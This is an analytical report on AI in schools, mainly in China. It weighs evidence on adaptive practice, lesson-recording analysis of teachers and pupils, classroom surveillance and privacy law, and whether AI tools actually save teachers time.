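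Pupils with the personalised order scored 0.15 standard deviations higher in a written exam without devices, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 56th percentile. Chung and colleagues equate the gain to six to nine months of schooling, using general estimates of how much pupils learn in a year. That conversion is doubtful for a first course in programming, where almost everything a beginner knows comes from the course. The analysis covers only 770 of the 1,047 participants, because the researchers excluded pupils who dropped out, were suspected of cheating or did not follow the standard programme. The number who dropped out did not differ significantly between the groups.

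The benefit went almost entirely to beginners, who gained 0.215 standard deviations, compared with 0.008 for pupils who already knew some Python. Pupils given the personalised order completed about as many problems as those without it, but they spent longer on them and had more useful conversations with the chatbot.

The results from Taipei and rural China may be compatible. About half the Taipei pupils were beginners and most of the others had programmed before, so a single order of problems was unlikely to suit everyone. Pupils who have followed the same maths textbook since first grade are probably more alike. If so, personalised practice should help more in optional subjects, in classes with many transfer pupils, or after a long school closure than in an ordinary maths lesson.

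*Learning with Machines*, a trial under way in eight rural middle schools, should provide evidence closer to current practice. Ninth-graders use the chatbot Doubao on tablets for two hours a day, taking a short test, getting a diagnosis and then practising with problems that adapt to them. Two hours is a lot of extra practice, so a gain would be evidence for personalisation only if the comparison pupils studied for as long.

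### The pupil who only gets easy work

A system that always matches difficulty to a pupil's current level can keep a weak pupil at that level. Suppose a girl struggles with fractions and gets only sums with equal denominators, such as 1/5 + 2/5. After three weeks she answers 95% of them correctly and her report looks excellent, but she has not yet seen sums like 1/2 + 1/3, which will be in the exam. The system has no evidence of whether she can do them, and if it requires evidence that she can before giving her harder questions, she will never get them.

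The Taipei trial guarded against this by requiring every pupil to complete at least two "very hard", two "hard" and two "medium" problems in each module, out of about fifteen. On average, the personalised order also gave pupils harder problems than the fixed order did. The trial is therefore evidence for personalisation with these minimums, and can't show what would have happened without them.

In a small pilot for the same project, with 28 pupils in the analysis, harder problems helped pupils who had used Python before but not those who hadn't. A beginner may learn nothing from a five-step problem if they can't do one of the steps. A reasonable rule for the fractions class would be to give every pupil one grade-level question a week, with a hint available, and to have the teacher look at the working. The teacher could then see which step the girl is missing if she gets it wrong, or move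 her on from the easy sums if she gets it right.

Confucius urged on his pupil Ran You because he was hesitant. A system that estimates only the chance of a correct answer cannot distinguish hesitation from ignorance, so it would probably have given Ran You easier work.

### The label that outlasts progress

Liu Jia, the education professor at Yangzhou, told 光明日报 that teachers should ask whether an algorithm's labels hide the potential of a pupil who is still developing. How long a label lasts depends partly on how it is calculated. Suppose a profile calls a pupil "weak" in a topic when fewer than 60% of all answers so far are correct. A boy gets 10 of his first 40 questions right and then suddenly understands the topic. He would need 35 correct answers in a row to lose the label, which would bring his score to 45 out of 75, or 60%.

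Bayesian knowledge tracing would detect improvement much sooner. With the numbers from the earlier example, a long run of wrong answers lowers the estimate to about 0.11, but three correct answers raise it to 0.95. A pupil who knows nothing would still guess three answers correctly in a row about once in 125 attempts. That risk is small when choosing the next exercise, because a mistaken promotion shows up within a few questions. Wrongly rating the boy "weak" can be harder to correct, because he may not get the questions that would disprove it.

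No formula helps once people use a label outside the system that produced it. A teacher who reads in September that a student is "weak in algebra" may seat him with the slower group, call on him less and pass the phrase on to next year's teacher. By then nobody may remember that the label was based on 40 answers. Schools could reduce this risk by storing the date and the number of answers with every judgement, and by giving a short new test before relying on an old judgement. They should also delete the conclusions from student profiles at the end of the school year, even if they keep the marks.

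### The school with a handful of tablets

In March 2026, officials said that AI applications covered 87.7% of Beijing's primary and secondary schools (Yang, 2026, *Beijing schools drive AI integration in education*). This figure may include schools where only teachers use the applications. Xinhua reports that classrooms at No. 9 Primary School in Shenyang's Hunnan District share "only a handful of tablets".

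If a class of 45 has six tablets for a 40-minute lesson, each pupil gets a little over five minutes alone with one. Alternatively, seven or eight pupils can share each tablet. Sharing works well for a group task, such as the portraits of Zhuge Liang that pupils at the school generated, but not for adaptive practice. If several pupils answer under one login, the system combines a strong pupil's correct answers with a weak pupil's mistakes and produces a profile that fits neither pupil.

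Such a school can still personalise teaching with paper worksheets. The pupils take a written test, the teacher scans it, and AI sorts the errors and drafts three worksheets for the teacher to check and print. Only the teacher needs a device. Pupils may lose little by this, since the software in the Shaanxi trial did no better than workbooks with the same content. But they would not get immediate feedback, and the worksheets could not adapt as they worked.

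Money for tablets might do more good elsewhere, especially in rural schools with greater needs. Leo He, a Hoover Institution researcher who worked in rural China, told ChinaTalk for *China's AI Education Experiment* that designated elite schools draw resources away from surrounding areas. The agencies want to promote intelligent technologies in central and western China and in rural schools, but they set no minimum number of devices. Some of these schools may lack the staff to check AI-generated worksheets, in which case a good printed workbook would be a safer purchase.

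Homework can widen the gap between pupils in the same class. Mo Ziqing, a sixth-grader at the Hunnan school, checks her work with Doubao. A classmate without a phone or computer at home can't, and may not receive a personalised assignment sent by app. A school with six tablets could reserve them for pupils without devices at home during the after-school session, and print the assignment for anyone who has to work at home without a screen.

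## Analysing what happens in the classroom

In the last sentence of Article 7, the Chinese Ministry of Education and its partner agencies call for using classroom behaviour analysis as evidence for teachers' professional development. For this, software analyses lesson recordings and describes what the teacher and pupils do.

A school can use the same recording to describe the teaching ("she asked 80 questions, and 60 had one right answer"), judge the teacher ("she asks too few open questions to be promoted") or monitor pupils ("the boy in seat 23 had his head down for twelve minutes"). A description only has to be accurate, but a judgement also needs a standard of good teaching and a fair way to compare teachers with very different classes. Monitoring needs a way to pick out individual pupils, and usually involves guessing what they are thinking or feeling.

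Some Chinese universities and researchers already combine these uses. *基于学生课堂行为时长的课堂教学质量评价方法* (2026) proposes rating teaching quality by how long students spend listening, taking notes, chatting, dozing or playing with their phones. A lecturer could therefore get a lower rating because the students had slept badly. A platform at Sun Yat-sen University gives immediate feedback to both teachers and administrators, according to Peking University's *Sun Yat-sen University’s AI-powered Classroom Teaching Evaluation Reform System*. Zhejiang University uses AI agents in its teaching inspections, according to the programme of a university teaching forum, 长三角高校教师教学发展联盟's *2026 年夏季论坛 嘉宾简介与发言摘要* (2026).

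In Article 5 of the plan, the agencies also encourage localities and schools to assess teachers' competency on a large scale and to train them according to the results. That article is about AI literacy, but Gansu's online "diagnosis" of young teachers covers their classroom teaching.

### From a recording to a report

The simplest systems need only a phone on the teacher's desk. Speech recognition transcribes the lesson and timestamps each sentence. It works fairly well for the teacher, who is close to the microphone, and much worse for a pupil speaking indistinctly at the back. Demszky, Liu and colleagues interviewed 13 Utah teachers who had used such a system for *Automated Feedback Improves Teachers’ Questioning Quality in Brick-and-Mortar Classrooms*, and 12 said inaccurate transcripts put them off. Sometimes the transcript recorded only that a student had spoken.

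The software then has to tell the speakers apart. It cuts the sound into short stretches, converts each into a list of numbers that describes the voice, and groups similar voices together. The largest group is usually the teacher's. Separating the voices of 45 children of the same age is much harder, especially when they answer in chorus, so many systems distinguish only between teacher and pupils. These systems can report how much pupils talk, but can't identify the pupils who never speak.

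Next, a language model sorts the sentences into types. The Utah system looked for "focusing questions", which press pupils to explain their thinking, such as "What do you mean by the angle of the line?" "What is the slope of this line?" does not count, because it leads pupils towards a set answer. The researchers trained the model on maths lesson transcripts in which people had labelled the questions.

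Classification errors matter more when a school compares teachers than when a teacher looks at one report. Suppose, as an invented example, that a system recognises 75% of open questions but also labels 10% of closed questions as open. If a teacher asks 20 open and 60 closed questions, the report will show 21 open questions, which is close to the true total, although six of them are actually closed. If a colleague asks 2 open and 78 closed questions, the report will show about nine open questions. The first teacher asked ten times as many open questions as the second, but the reports show little more than twice as many. Any classifier that makes both kinds of mistake will tend to shrink the differences between teachers in this way.

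Video adds posture and movement. Some systems find points such as the shoulders, elbows and wrists in each frame, then use them to identify behaviour. A wrist above the head for several frames, for example, counts as a raised hand. Other systems learn directly from labelled pictures. The labels in *SCB-Dataset* (2023) mark the teacher separately, so that a program can distinguish a teacher writing on the blackboard from a pupil doing so.

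Such systems can measure a lot without analysing the content of the lesson. *On the development of an AI performance and behavioural measures for teaching* (2025) describes a project in Singapore that recorded university teachers' position, gestures, use of teaching tools and manner of speaking. The researchers postponed studying what the teachers said, pending approval from an ethics board. A teacher might learn from these measurements that she always stands on the left and speaks in a monotone, but not that her explanation was wrong.

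*StuArt* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) presents a camera-based system that tracks when pupils raise their hands, stand, sleep, yawn and smile throughout a lesson. It stores the results by seat number instead of name to protect privacy, but this gives little protection within the school, since any teacher with a seating plan can look up the name. Zhou and colleagues describe the five behaviours as highly related to engagement, but a pupil can yawn while following every word, and one who sits still may not be paying attention.

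### A lesson in two numbers

Student–teacher (S–T) analysis is one of the simplest ways to describe a lesson and long predates AI. An observer notes at regular intervals whether the teacher or the pupils are active. "T" stands for the teacher conveying something through speech or visuals, such as writing on the board. Everything else is "S", including pupils' answers, silent exercises and pauses.

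A 45-minute lesson sampled every 30 seconds gives 90 samples. Suppose 54 of them are T, and the sequence of letters falls into 28 unbroken runs of T or S. The teacher's share of the lesson (*Rt*) and the switching rate (*Ch*) are then:

*Rt* = T samples ÷ all samples = 54 ÷ 90 = 0.6

*Ch* = (runs − 1) ÷ all samples = 27 ÷ 90 = 0.3

The formula subtracts 1 because 28 runs have only 27 switches between them. Researchers usually apply these thresholds:

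| Type of lesson | Teacher's share | Switching rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | 0.3 or less | – |
| Lecture | 0.7 or more | – |
| Dialogue | – | 0.4 or more |
| Mixed | Between 0.3 and 0.7 | Below 0.4 |

The example is therefore a mixed lesson. AI reduces the work of measuring, because a program that can tell the teacher's voice from the pupils' can produce most of the letters without an observer. It can also sample far more often, but this affects the switching rate. At one sample every three seconds, the same lesson has 900 samples. Even if the program detects 150 switches instead of 27, the switching rate falls to 0.17. To count as dialogue, the lesson would need 360 switches, or one every seven and a half seconds. Schools can't compare switching rates unless they use the same interval, and thresholds that suit one interval may not suit another.

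The two numbers also leave out what anyone said. A teacher who asks "Is it five?" gets the same letter as one who asks "Why is it five?", and three minutes of confused silence count as pupil activity. Ding Ying and Yang Kaicheng compared several such methods in *教学分析方法的对比研究*. They found clear weaknesses in the coding and scientific standard of those based on behaviour, and preferred one that treats teaching as a system of information. S–T analysis can still show teachers, for example, that they were active for 80% of a lesson they remember as a discussion, but it can't show whether that was a mistake, since a new topic may need a lecture.

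### What happens when teachers get feedback

The best evidence comes from a series of randomised trials led by Dorottya Demszky of Stanford University. In the earliest, Demszky, Liu and colleagues tested the tool M-Powering Teachers with instructors in an online programming course. It measured "uptake", or building on what a student has said, for example by repeating the idea and asking a question about it. The later trials covered online mentoring, ordinary school lessons in Utah and group tutoring for the SAT, an American university entrance test.

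| Setting | Effect on teaching | Effect on learners |
|---|---|---|
| Online programming course, 1,136 instructors | 13% more uptake | Some signs of greater satisfaction and more completed assignments |
| One-to-one online mentoring | 10% more uptake; mentors talked 5% less | More favourable views of the experience |
| Maths and science lessons in Utah, 224 teachers | 20% more focusing questions | No clear change in talk or reasoning |
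| SAT maths tutoring, 1,030 volunteer tutors | 8% more invitations to share ideas; 9% more uptake | 15% more spoken reasoning; no clear change in practice tests |

The Utah trial is the most relevant to Article 7 because it took place in ordinary classrooms. All the teachers recorded lessons on a phone and received a general report, but only a randomly chosen group also got feedback on focusing questions. This inexpensive feedback led them to ask about 4.6 more focusing questions an hour than the control group, which asked 22.6, even though they opened only 53% to 65% of the weekly emails.

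It is less clear whether the pupils benefited. Demszky and colleagues had expected more focusing questions to lead to more pupil talk and reasoning, but found no significant change in either. The poor transcripts of pupils' speech may have hidden a small improvement. Or teachers may have asked more of these questions without giving pupils more time to think before answering.

The SAT trial had broadly similar results. In *Automated Feedback to Peer Tutors Increases Their Talk Moves and Learner Reasoning*, Demszky, Hicke and colleagues (2026) gave tutors statistics, examples from their own sessions and suggestions written by a language model. Learners' reasoning increased by 15%, which amounts to only about one more piece of spoken reasoning every four hours for a whole group. Tutors without feedback did 91.5% of the talking, and those with feedback did about as much. Also showing learners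 how much of the session they had talked made no further difference to the discussion.

In interviews, tutors said they tried to follow the advice but learners often stayed silent. Most found the suggestions more useful than the excerpts from their sessions, and three said they had started asking learners what questions they had instead of "any questions?" The researchers had included that example in the language model's instructions. It is probably good advice, but it also shows that a single line written by a developer can change the way teachers speak. In a national system, such a line could reach millions of lessons, so developers should have good evidence for it.

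None of the four trials showed a gain in test scores. An earlier pilot on the SAT platform found better practice-test results when tutors and learners both got feedback, but the much larger trial did not confirm this. Demszky and colleagues also cite an experiment in which novice tutors received expert-like suggestions during their sessions, and their students were four percentage points more likely to master a topic. Advice during a lesson may help learners more than a report afterwards, although a teacher with 45 pupils has less opportunity to read it than an online tutor does.

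### Reports in Chinese schools

The largest published description of Chinese lessons comes from East China Normal University in Shanghai. Gao Yihe and Yang Xiaozhe used an AI system to analyse recordings of 1,008 lessons in grades one to nine, according to AlphaGalileo's *Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Conduct Classroom Intelligent Analysis of Real Classrooms*. Teachers' presentations took up 51.9% of lesson time, exchanges between teacher and pupils 30.5%, individual work 12.3% and group work 5.3%, or about two minutes of a 40-minute lesson. Teachers presented more and asked fewer open questions in the higher grades.

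This is a good use of the technology because having people watch 1,008 lessons would be expensive, and errors about one teacher have little effect on an average. Nobody has to rank the teachers, either. The system worked less well outside language-based subjects, for example in physical education, where much of the teaching is movement.

The university also helps schools use such reports in teaching research. East China Normal University's *AI-Empowered Teaching* (2025) describes an event at a primary school in Ningbo in October 2025, where teachers watched a science lesson and compared their notes with an AI report. The report gave the teacher a low rating for how evenly they spread their attention around the room, and the observers had also noticed that the groups at the back took part less. The observers saw that some groups were slow to record their results, which the AI had missed.

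The observers thought the teacher had asked many open questions, but the AI counted mostly closed ones. The university's account treats the AI's count as objective and concludes that the teacher should ask fewer yes-or-no questions. The observers may well have been wrong, since people easily remember one good question and forget ten routine ones. But the AI may also have been wrong, because a question such as "What can you see?" can be open or closed depending on what answers the teacher will accept. The teachers could have settled the disagreement in a few minutes by reading twenty questions from the transcript.

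Teachers at a school in Yongkang, also in Zhejiang province, start from the pupils' homework instead. They look for common errors, then use the AI report to find the step missing from the lesson. This seems a better use of the report than trying to raise a rating, because the teachers begin with something the pupils have failed to learn and can check the next homework to see whether changing the lesson worked.

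Much less is known about the effects. *AI is a New Partner*, a conference paper presented in April 2026, studied 11 teachers at two Chinese schools that used AI reports in their teaching research. It found that the reports helped teachers diagnose problems and redesign lessons, but that teachers could also come to rely on them too much or distort their teaching to suit the measures. The study used interviews and documents and did not compare these teachers with others. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared AI feedback with a teacher's feedback for 39 trainee maths teachers practising in simulated lessons. Both groups became more confident in their teaching, but this does not show that they taught better.

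AI tools for improving teaching have spread faster than evidence that they work. Beijing Normal University (2026) reports that its professional development platform for teachers had reached more than 5,600 rural schools and 150,000 registered teachers by January 2026. The platform profiles each teacher's abilities and recommends suitable training and materials. Rural teachers may have the most to gain from such advice because they seldom have an expert nearby. But registrations do not show how many teachers use the platform or teach better because of it, and there seems to be no randomised trial of feedback based on lesson recordings in Chinese schools.

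### The cameras at Hangzhou No. 11

The best-known Chinese case involves monitoring pupils. In May 2018, Chinese media reported that Hangzhou No. 11 High School had installed a "smart classroom behaviour management system", developed with the camera maker Hikvision. Three cameras above the blackboard scanned the class every 30 seconds. The software took attendance by face recognition and identified six types of behaviour, such as reading, writing, raising a hand and lying on the desk. It also identified seven facial expressions, including happy, sad, angry and afraid.

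The deputy head, Zhang Guanqun, said the system would help teachers improve their lessons. He said it protected privacy because the school kept behaviour data on a local server and did not store the images. One pupil told reporters that they no longer dared to let their mind wander. Many people online were alarmed, and asked whether children who felt watched would learn to think or only to look attentive.

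The pupil's remark suggests a problem with the data as well as with the surveillance. Once pupils know that the camera system gives higher scores for an upright posture and an alert face, they can sit up and look alert without listening. Attention scores would then rise, and the teacher would lose a useful sign that the lesson was dull.

National education officials took a public position on face recognition in schools more than a year later. In September 2019, reports that China Pharmaceutical University in Nanjing had put face-recognition cameras in classrooms caused a new controversy. Lei Chaozi, then head of the education ministry's science and technology department, said the ministry would restrict and manage the technology, and asked schools to collect as little information about students as possible. The following month, an education authority in Jinhua, Zhejiang, told a primary school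 to stop using headbands that were supposed to measure pupils' concentration from their brain activity. At that point, the ministry had not banned cameras that analyse behaviour.

### What the law allows

China's rules have become much stricter since then. The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, treats biometric data and all personal information about children under 14 as sensitive. A school may process such information only for a specific purpose, with sufficient need and under strict protection. If it relies on consent, it must obtain separate consent, which for children under 14 must come from a parent or guardian.

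A grade-eight class usually has pupils on both sides of the age limit, so a school that wants to film it may need consent from some pupils and from other pupils' parents. If one family refuses, the school has to keep that child out of the recording or not record at all. Families may find it hard to refuse a school that will teach and assess their child for years, so a signed form may be weak evidence that they agreed freely.

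The law also restricts cameras and identification equipment in public places to what public security requires, and operators need separate consent to use the images for other purposes. It does not state whether a classroom is a public place. If it is, a school would need separate consent to analyse lessons with its security cameras. The question matters because the agencies also want AI to search large amounts of campus monitoring data for safety risks, and the same cameras could easily be used for both purposes.

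Separate national measures on face recognition have also applied since June 2025. Organisations must assess the effects on personal information before using the technology, and may not make it the only way to verify identity if another method would serve the same purpose. A teacher can take attendance by calling names, so a school would struggle to justify compulsory face scans for it. The measures are mainly about identifying people, so a system that counts raised hands without recognising anybody may fall outside them. The general law still applies if the school can link the results to a pupil by seat.

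Teachers have less protection than pupils. The teacher guidance requires separate consent for recording a lesson, but it has no penalties. The Personal Information Protection Law lets employers process some information without consent when lawful personnel management requires it, and a school might rely on this for appraisals. Teachers could still ask for an explanation of an automated decision that greatly affects them, and refuse one made by a machine alone. A head teacher could get round the right to refuse fairly easily by signing whatever the system recommends.

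The European Union's AI Act deals with emotions more directly. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as faces or voices, in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers teachers as well as pupils. EU lawmakers justified it partly by the weak scientific basis of such systems, since the way people express a feeling varies between cultures, between situations and even within one person. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines give the use of emotion recognition to infer students' attention as an example of a banned use in schools.

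The expression analysis at Hangzhou No. 11 would almost certainly be illegal under the EU's ban on emotion recognition in schools. The ban doesn't cover counting raised hands or sorting the questions in a transcript. A system may also detect that a pupil is smiling, but may not infer from this that the pupil is happy. Chinese law seems to have no equivalent ban, so a Chinese school has to judge a similar system by the more general tests of purpose and necessity. An attention score based on facial expressions should fail these tests, because a measure that doesn't reliably show attention can hardly be necessary for improving it.

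### Supporting teachers or watching them

The plan's English translators describe it as covering "classroom surveillance", although the purpose given in Article 7 is to help teachers improve. The disagreement is mostly about whether stating that purpose is enough to reassure the people being recorded.

Supporters of classroom analysis reply that recordings can help teachers reflect on their own work. Stanford University's press release, *Feedback from an AI-driven tool improves teaching, research finds* (2023), compares M-Powering Teachers to a fitness tracker, which gives users information for their own benefit, and says the tool is not meant for surveillance or evaluation. Xinhua reports that Wang Hong, a professor at South China Normal University, similarly told the December 2026 forum in Guangzhou that AI is useful when it lets teachers reflect on their work, but not when it subjects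 them to excessive evaluation based on collected data. Andreas Schleicher of the OECD said there that AI should "empower teachers, not just watch them".

The comparison with a fitness tracker is fair as long as the teacher controls who sees the data. A runner whose employer receives the same data every evening is in a different position. In Utah, the company had told teachers that the feedback was private, but an instructional coach said that some still worried that principals or parents could see it.

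Chinese teachers are more used to being observed than many of their foreign colleagues, because open lessons and group discussion are a normal part of teaching research. This weakens the objection somewhat. But a colleague sitting at the back sees one lesson, usually prepared for the occasion, and leaves with only notes and memories. A permanent camera records every lesson, including the bad ones, and a future head teacher can search the recordings for reasons to criticise someone.

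There is a reasonable case for using recordings in appraisals too. A head teacher who visits once a year may see an unusually good or bad lesson, and may prefer teachers who teach as they do. Twenty recorded lessons would be a fairer sample. A private report also doesn't help pupils if their teacher never reads it. In Utah, only about a fifth of teachers opened the detailed page in any week.

For now, the case against using this analysis to appraise teachers is stronger. Classification errors can distort comparisons between teachers, and teachers can easily raise a count without improving the lesson. If promotion depended on focusing questions, a teacher could keep asking "What do you think?" and ignore the answers. The Utah results are also evidence only for private feedback for teachers' own development. Teachers who expected an appraisal might record only their safest lessons, or stop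 trying methods that could fail.

A school that wants the benefits could let teachers decide which lessons to record, use sound instead of video, delete each recording once the teacher has checked the transcript, and give the head teacher only school-wide averages. Teachers could still choose to show a report to a coach or colleague, which seems to make the report more useful. In Utah, 12 of the 13 teachers interviewed said that having a person help them at the start made the feedback easier to trust, understand and use.

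## Whether AI reduces teachers' workload

Suppose a teacher needs an hour to write a worksheet by hand and 15 minutes with AI. The teacher can write one worksheet and stop 45 minutes earlier, which reduces the burden, or spend the full hour writing four versions for pupils at different levels, which is more efficient and may help the pupils but saves the teacher no time. The plan promises both a lighter burden and greater efficiency in a single phrase, so it is easy to mistake evidence of efficiency for evidence of a lighter workload.

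The argument that AI lightens the workload needs three premises:

1. AI can do tasks that take up much of a teacher's time.
2. Checking AI's work takes less time than doing the tasks by hand.
3. Other work does not fill the time saved.

If only the first two hold, teachers get more done in the same hours.

### Where the hours go

TALIS, the OECD's international survey of teachers, covers Shanghai but not the rest of mainland China. In the 2024 round, teachers of roughly grades 7 to 9 worked an average of 41 hours a week across the OECD, according to Tushara's *S'pore teachers teach and mark less, but work longer*, a report for the Straits Times. Full-time teachers spent 22.7 hours teaching, 7.4 preparing lessons and 3.0 on paperwork and other administration. If these figures can be combined, about eight hours remain for marking, meetings, communicating with parents and other work.

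More than half of the average week is therefore time that AI can't save, because the length of a lesson is fixed. The remaining hours are still worth reducing, especially in Shanghai. In the 2018 round, the city's teachers worked 45.3 hours a week and spent a lot of time preparing lessons, talking to colleagues and marking, according to China Daily's *Shanghai middle school teachers top global survey in class efficiency*. They have also taken up AI quickly. Shanghai Normal University's *SHNU International and Comparative Education Research Institute Releases Shanghai TALIS Survey* (2025) reports that in the 2024 round, 53.3% of them used AI for their work, against an OECD average of 36.3%.

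Marking is a particularly promising target for AI. The OECD's *TALIS 2024 Insights and Interpretations* (2025) reports that 40% of teachers across the OECD name too much marking as a source of stress. Schools also have a reason to care about workload, since the OECD's *Results from TALIS 2024* (2025) finds that working conditions influence teachers' decisions to stay in the job more than salaries do.

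In China, many complaints about teachers' workload concern inspections, forms and campaigns for other government departments. In December 2019, the general offices of the CCP Central Committee and the State Council told local authorities to cut inspections and appraisals of schools and teachers by at least half, and to stop assigning teachers tasks unrelated to education. They also told officials not to judge work merely by records such as screenshots uploaded to a WeChat group or a government app. Other policies have since added work. Under the "double reduction" reforms of 2021, for example, the education ministry told schools to offer at least two hours of after-school services every weekday.

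AI can draft a form or summarise a meeting, but it can't stand in for a teacher whom officials have sent to work elsewhere. One maths teacher in *Standard-Anchored Delegation*, an interview study in the Pakistani province of Punjab, had missed about a month of lessons because of polio campaigns, elections and exam supervision. Abolishing such a duty saves all the time it takes and leaves no AI output to check. AI may also prolong unnecessary paperwork, because officials have less reason to abolish a report that teachers can produce in five minutes.

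### What checking costs

Marking homework by hand for a class of 45 would take 135 minutes at three minutes per script. If a machine marked the scripts, with ten minutes for scanning and one minute for the teacher to review each script, the job would take 55 minutes, saving 80. If the teacher then had to re-mark a fifth of the scripts, those nine would take another 27 minutes and the saving would fall to 53 minutes.

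More generally, if *r* is the number of minutes spent reviewing each script and *f* is the share that the teacher marks again:

Minutes saved = 135 − 10 − 45*r* − 135*f*

| Review of each script | Share marked again | Total time with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | None | 55 minutes | 80 minutes |
| 1 minute | A fifth | 82 minutes | 53 minutes |
| 1 minute | A third | 100 minutes | 35 minutes |
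| 2 minutes | A fifth | 127 minutes | 8 minutes |

The time saved depends more on how long the teacher spends reviewing the AI's marks than on how fast the machine is. Cutting the scanning time from ten minutes to five saves five minutes, but spending another minute on each of the 45 scripts adds 45 minutes. A teacher may be able to check a vocabulary exercise at a glance, but has to read a composition to judge its mark, and reading is much of the work of marking. The third row of the table is plausible, since a third of the AI's marks differed a lot from the teacher's in the small comparison at Zijingang Primary School.

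The machine also saves little time on work that teachers already mark quickly. If a vocabulary quiz takes 30 seconds a script, marking the whole class by hand takes about 23 minutes. With the machine, it takes about 21 minutes, including ten minutes of scanning and 15 seconds to check each script. To save much time, the teacher would have to check a sample instead of every script, which is reasonable if the school knows the machine's error rate on that kind of quiz.

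Checking is just as important in lesson preparation, but harder to time. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* describes checking as work that institutions often fail to count. A science teacher in the study twice failed to teach an unfamiliar topic with AI's help, and succeeded only after going back to the textbook. A record of how quickly AI produced the material would leave out most of the time the teacher spent.

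Schools can move some of the checking away from classroom teachers. One coordinator in Punjab reviewed her colleagues' AI-assisted work, which helped them but gave her another task. Her hours should be subtracted from the time the school saves. The private-school teachers generally had more support, while most of the government-school teachers checked alone, often with larger classes and more duties outside teaching.

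Some teachers also choose to give up time that AI could save them. Several government-school teachers did not let AI mark quizzes, even with an answer key, because they expected pupils to look for signs of the teacher's own effort. Chinese teachers who add handwritten comments to machine-marked essays use part of the saved time to show pupils that a person has read their work. This time may be well spent, but it reduces the hours saved.

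### The English trial

The strongest evidence on time comes from a 2024 trial in England, funded by the Education Endowment Foundation and the Hg Foundation. In *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, Roy, Poet and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 68 secondary schools, with 259 science teachers, to two groups. Teachers in one group used ChatGPT and an online guide to prepare lessons for Years 7 and 8 (ages 11 to 13). Teachers in the other prepared the same kinds of lessons without generative AI. The trial ran for ten weeks of the summer term, and the main comparison covered the last five.

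In those weeks, teachers with ChatGPT spent 56.2 minutes a week preparing the lessons, 25.3 minutes (31%) less than the 81.5 minutes the others spent. A panel of science teachers who did not know the project's purpose ranked samples of the materials and found no difference in quality between the groups. That result is less certain, because teachers sent in fewer samples than the researchers had hoped for and probably chose their best.

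The teachers in the trial used ChatGPT 3.5, which is now a very old model. Poet and Aston report in *Teachers’ use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time* that the teachers typically used it for only about a third of the lessons, usually to help with one activity, such as a quiz. The teachers also used it less as the trial went on, partly because many departments already had their own slides and worksheets.

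The saving is surprisingly large given how little teachers used ChatGPT. They taught these classes for about five hours a week, so the group without AI spent about 16 minutes preparing each hour of teaching. If all of the saving came from a third of the lessons, ChatGPT saved about 15 minutes on each of them, nearly all of the average preparation time. Teachers may have used it for the lessons that needed the most work, while ready-made lessons needed almost none. They also knew which group they were in and recorded their own time in weekly diaries, so some may have overstated the saving because they expected one.

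The researchers registered the trial on 25 July 2024, after the teachers had started (ISRCTN, *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, 2024). Registering it beforehand would have protected better against a change of plan. Random assignment still makes the trial much better evidence than teachers' impressions. The Education Endowment Foundation's *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* gives the result on preparation time a high security rating.

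A comparison group matters here because preparation time may have fallen even without AI. NFER's *Using ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, a summary by the research foundation that ran the trial, reports that teachers spent about two hours a week preparing these lessons at the start, while the group without AI later spent only 81.5 minutes. The starting figure may come from a different kind of question, and teachers' work follows a different pattern in the summer term. Even so, a study that had followed only the ChatGPT teachers could have reported a saving of more than an hour, about two and a half times the difference between the groups.

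Teachers who were less confident in their knowledge of science saved more time. AI may have given them explanations they would otherwise have had to look up. They may also have skipped checks that a more knowledgeable teacher would have made, or not known what to check. Only the first would be a real saving, but time diaries can't separate the two.

The researchers did not measure whether teachers worked fewer hours overall. Some teachers said they had reduced their workload, while others spent the saved time on more planning, marking or administration. Both groups were also told to do no more preparation than usual, so nobody expected the ChatGPT teachers to use the saved time to make extra worksheets. This may have made it easier to save time than it would be in an ordinary school.

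If AI cut the average OECD teacher's 7.4 hours of weekly preparation by the same 31%, it would save about two hours and 20 minutes, or between 5% and 6% of a 41-hour week. That would be worthwhile, but it would not transform the job. The estimate is rough because science teachers with shared materials may not be typical and current models are far more capable than the ones those teachers used.

### Larger savings, weaker evidence

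Later studies of lesson preparation report bigger savings but rely on weaker comparisons. *Shiksha Copilot* (2025) studied an AI lesson planner in government schools in the Indian state of Karnataka. It compared planning time before and after the tool was introduced and found that teachers saved an average of 2.02 hours a week. The savings varied widely, with a standard deviation of 4.1 hours. If the changes followed a normal distribution, about three in ten teachers would have spent more time on planning than before.

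Teachers who used the tool more saved 2.64 hours, and those who used it less saved 1.50. The fairly large saving in the second group suggests that something besides the tool may have reduced planning time, as seems to have happened in England. The teachers also recovered much of the time they had spent writing plans by hand in a format that administrators required. AI relieved them of that burden, but administrators could have done so more simply by accepting shorter plans.

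*ConnectED* (2026), which describes a Vietnamese lesson-planning system, reports the largest time savings. Preparing a 45-minute lesson took three to four hours by hand, 60 to 90 minutes with an ordinary chatbot and 15 to 20 minutes with ConnectED. Teachers spent most of those 15 to 20 minutes reviewing and approving the material.

Three hours may be realistic for preparing a complete set of new materials, but it can't be the normal preparation time for a lesson, because a teacher with 15 lessons a week would then spend 45 hours preparing. The English teachers without AI spent about 16 minutes preparing for each hour of teaching because they could reuse existing materials. ConnectED might therefore save no time for a teacher who already has a good stock of lessons.

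Chinese surveys show that many teachers use AI and think it helps, but they give little idea of how much time it saves. In a 2025 national report on teachers' digital literacy, quoted by 光明日报, 81% of teachers said that AI saves preparation time. A teacher could agree with that whether AI saved them five minutes a week or five hours. The figure also covers only preparation, so it doesn't show whether AI changes the time teachers spend on the rest of their work.

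The 2026 survey of 86,000 teachers by the ministry's educational technology centre has the same limitation. 中国教育报 reports that 92.3% had used AI in classroom teaching and 96.1% said they were actively learning about and trying more AI tools, but it gives no survey figure for hours saved. These results suggest rapid adoption, though learning to use new tools is also work.

Individual teachers have given more precise estimates. Xu Sijie, a maths teacher in Shenzhen, told 中国教育报 that a marking machine had cut daily marking by more than 1.5 hours and saved five to six hours a week. Saving 1.5 hours a day would come to 7.5 hours over five days, but both figures can be right if Xu sets homework on about four days a week or if other tasks use up some of the time saved. The estimate is credible for a teacher with a lot of routine marking, but Xu may not be a typical user, since the newspaper had no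 reason to choose one.

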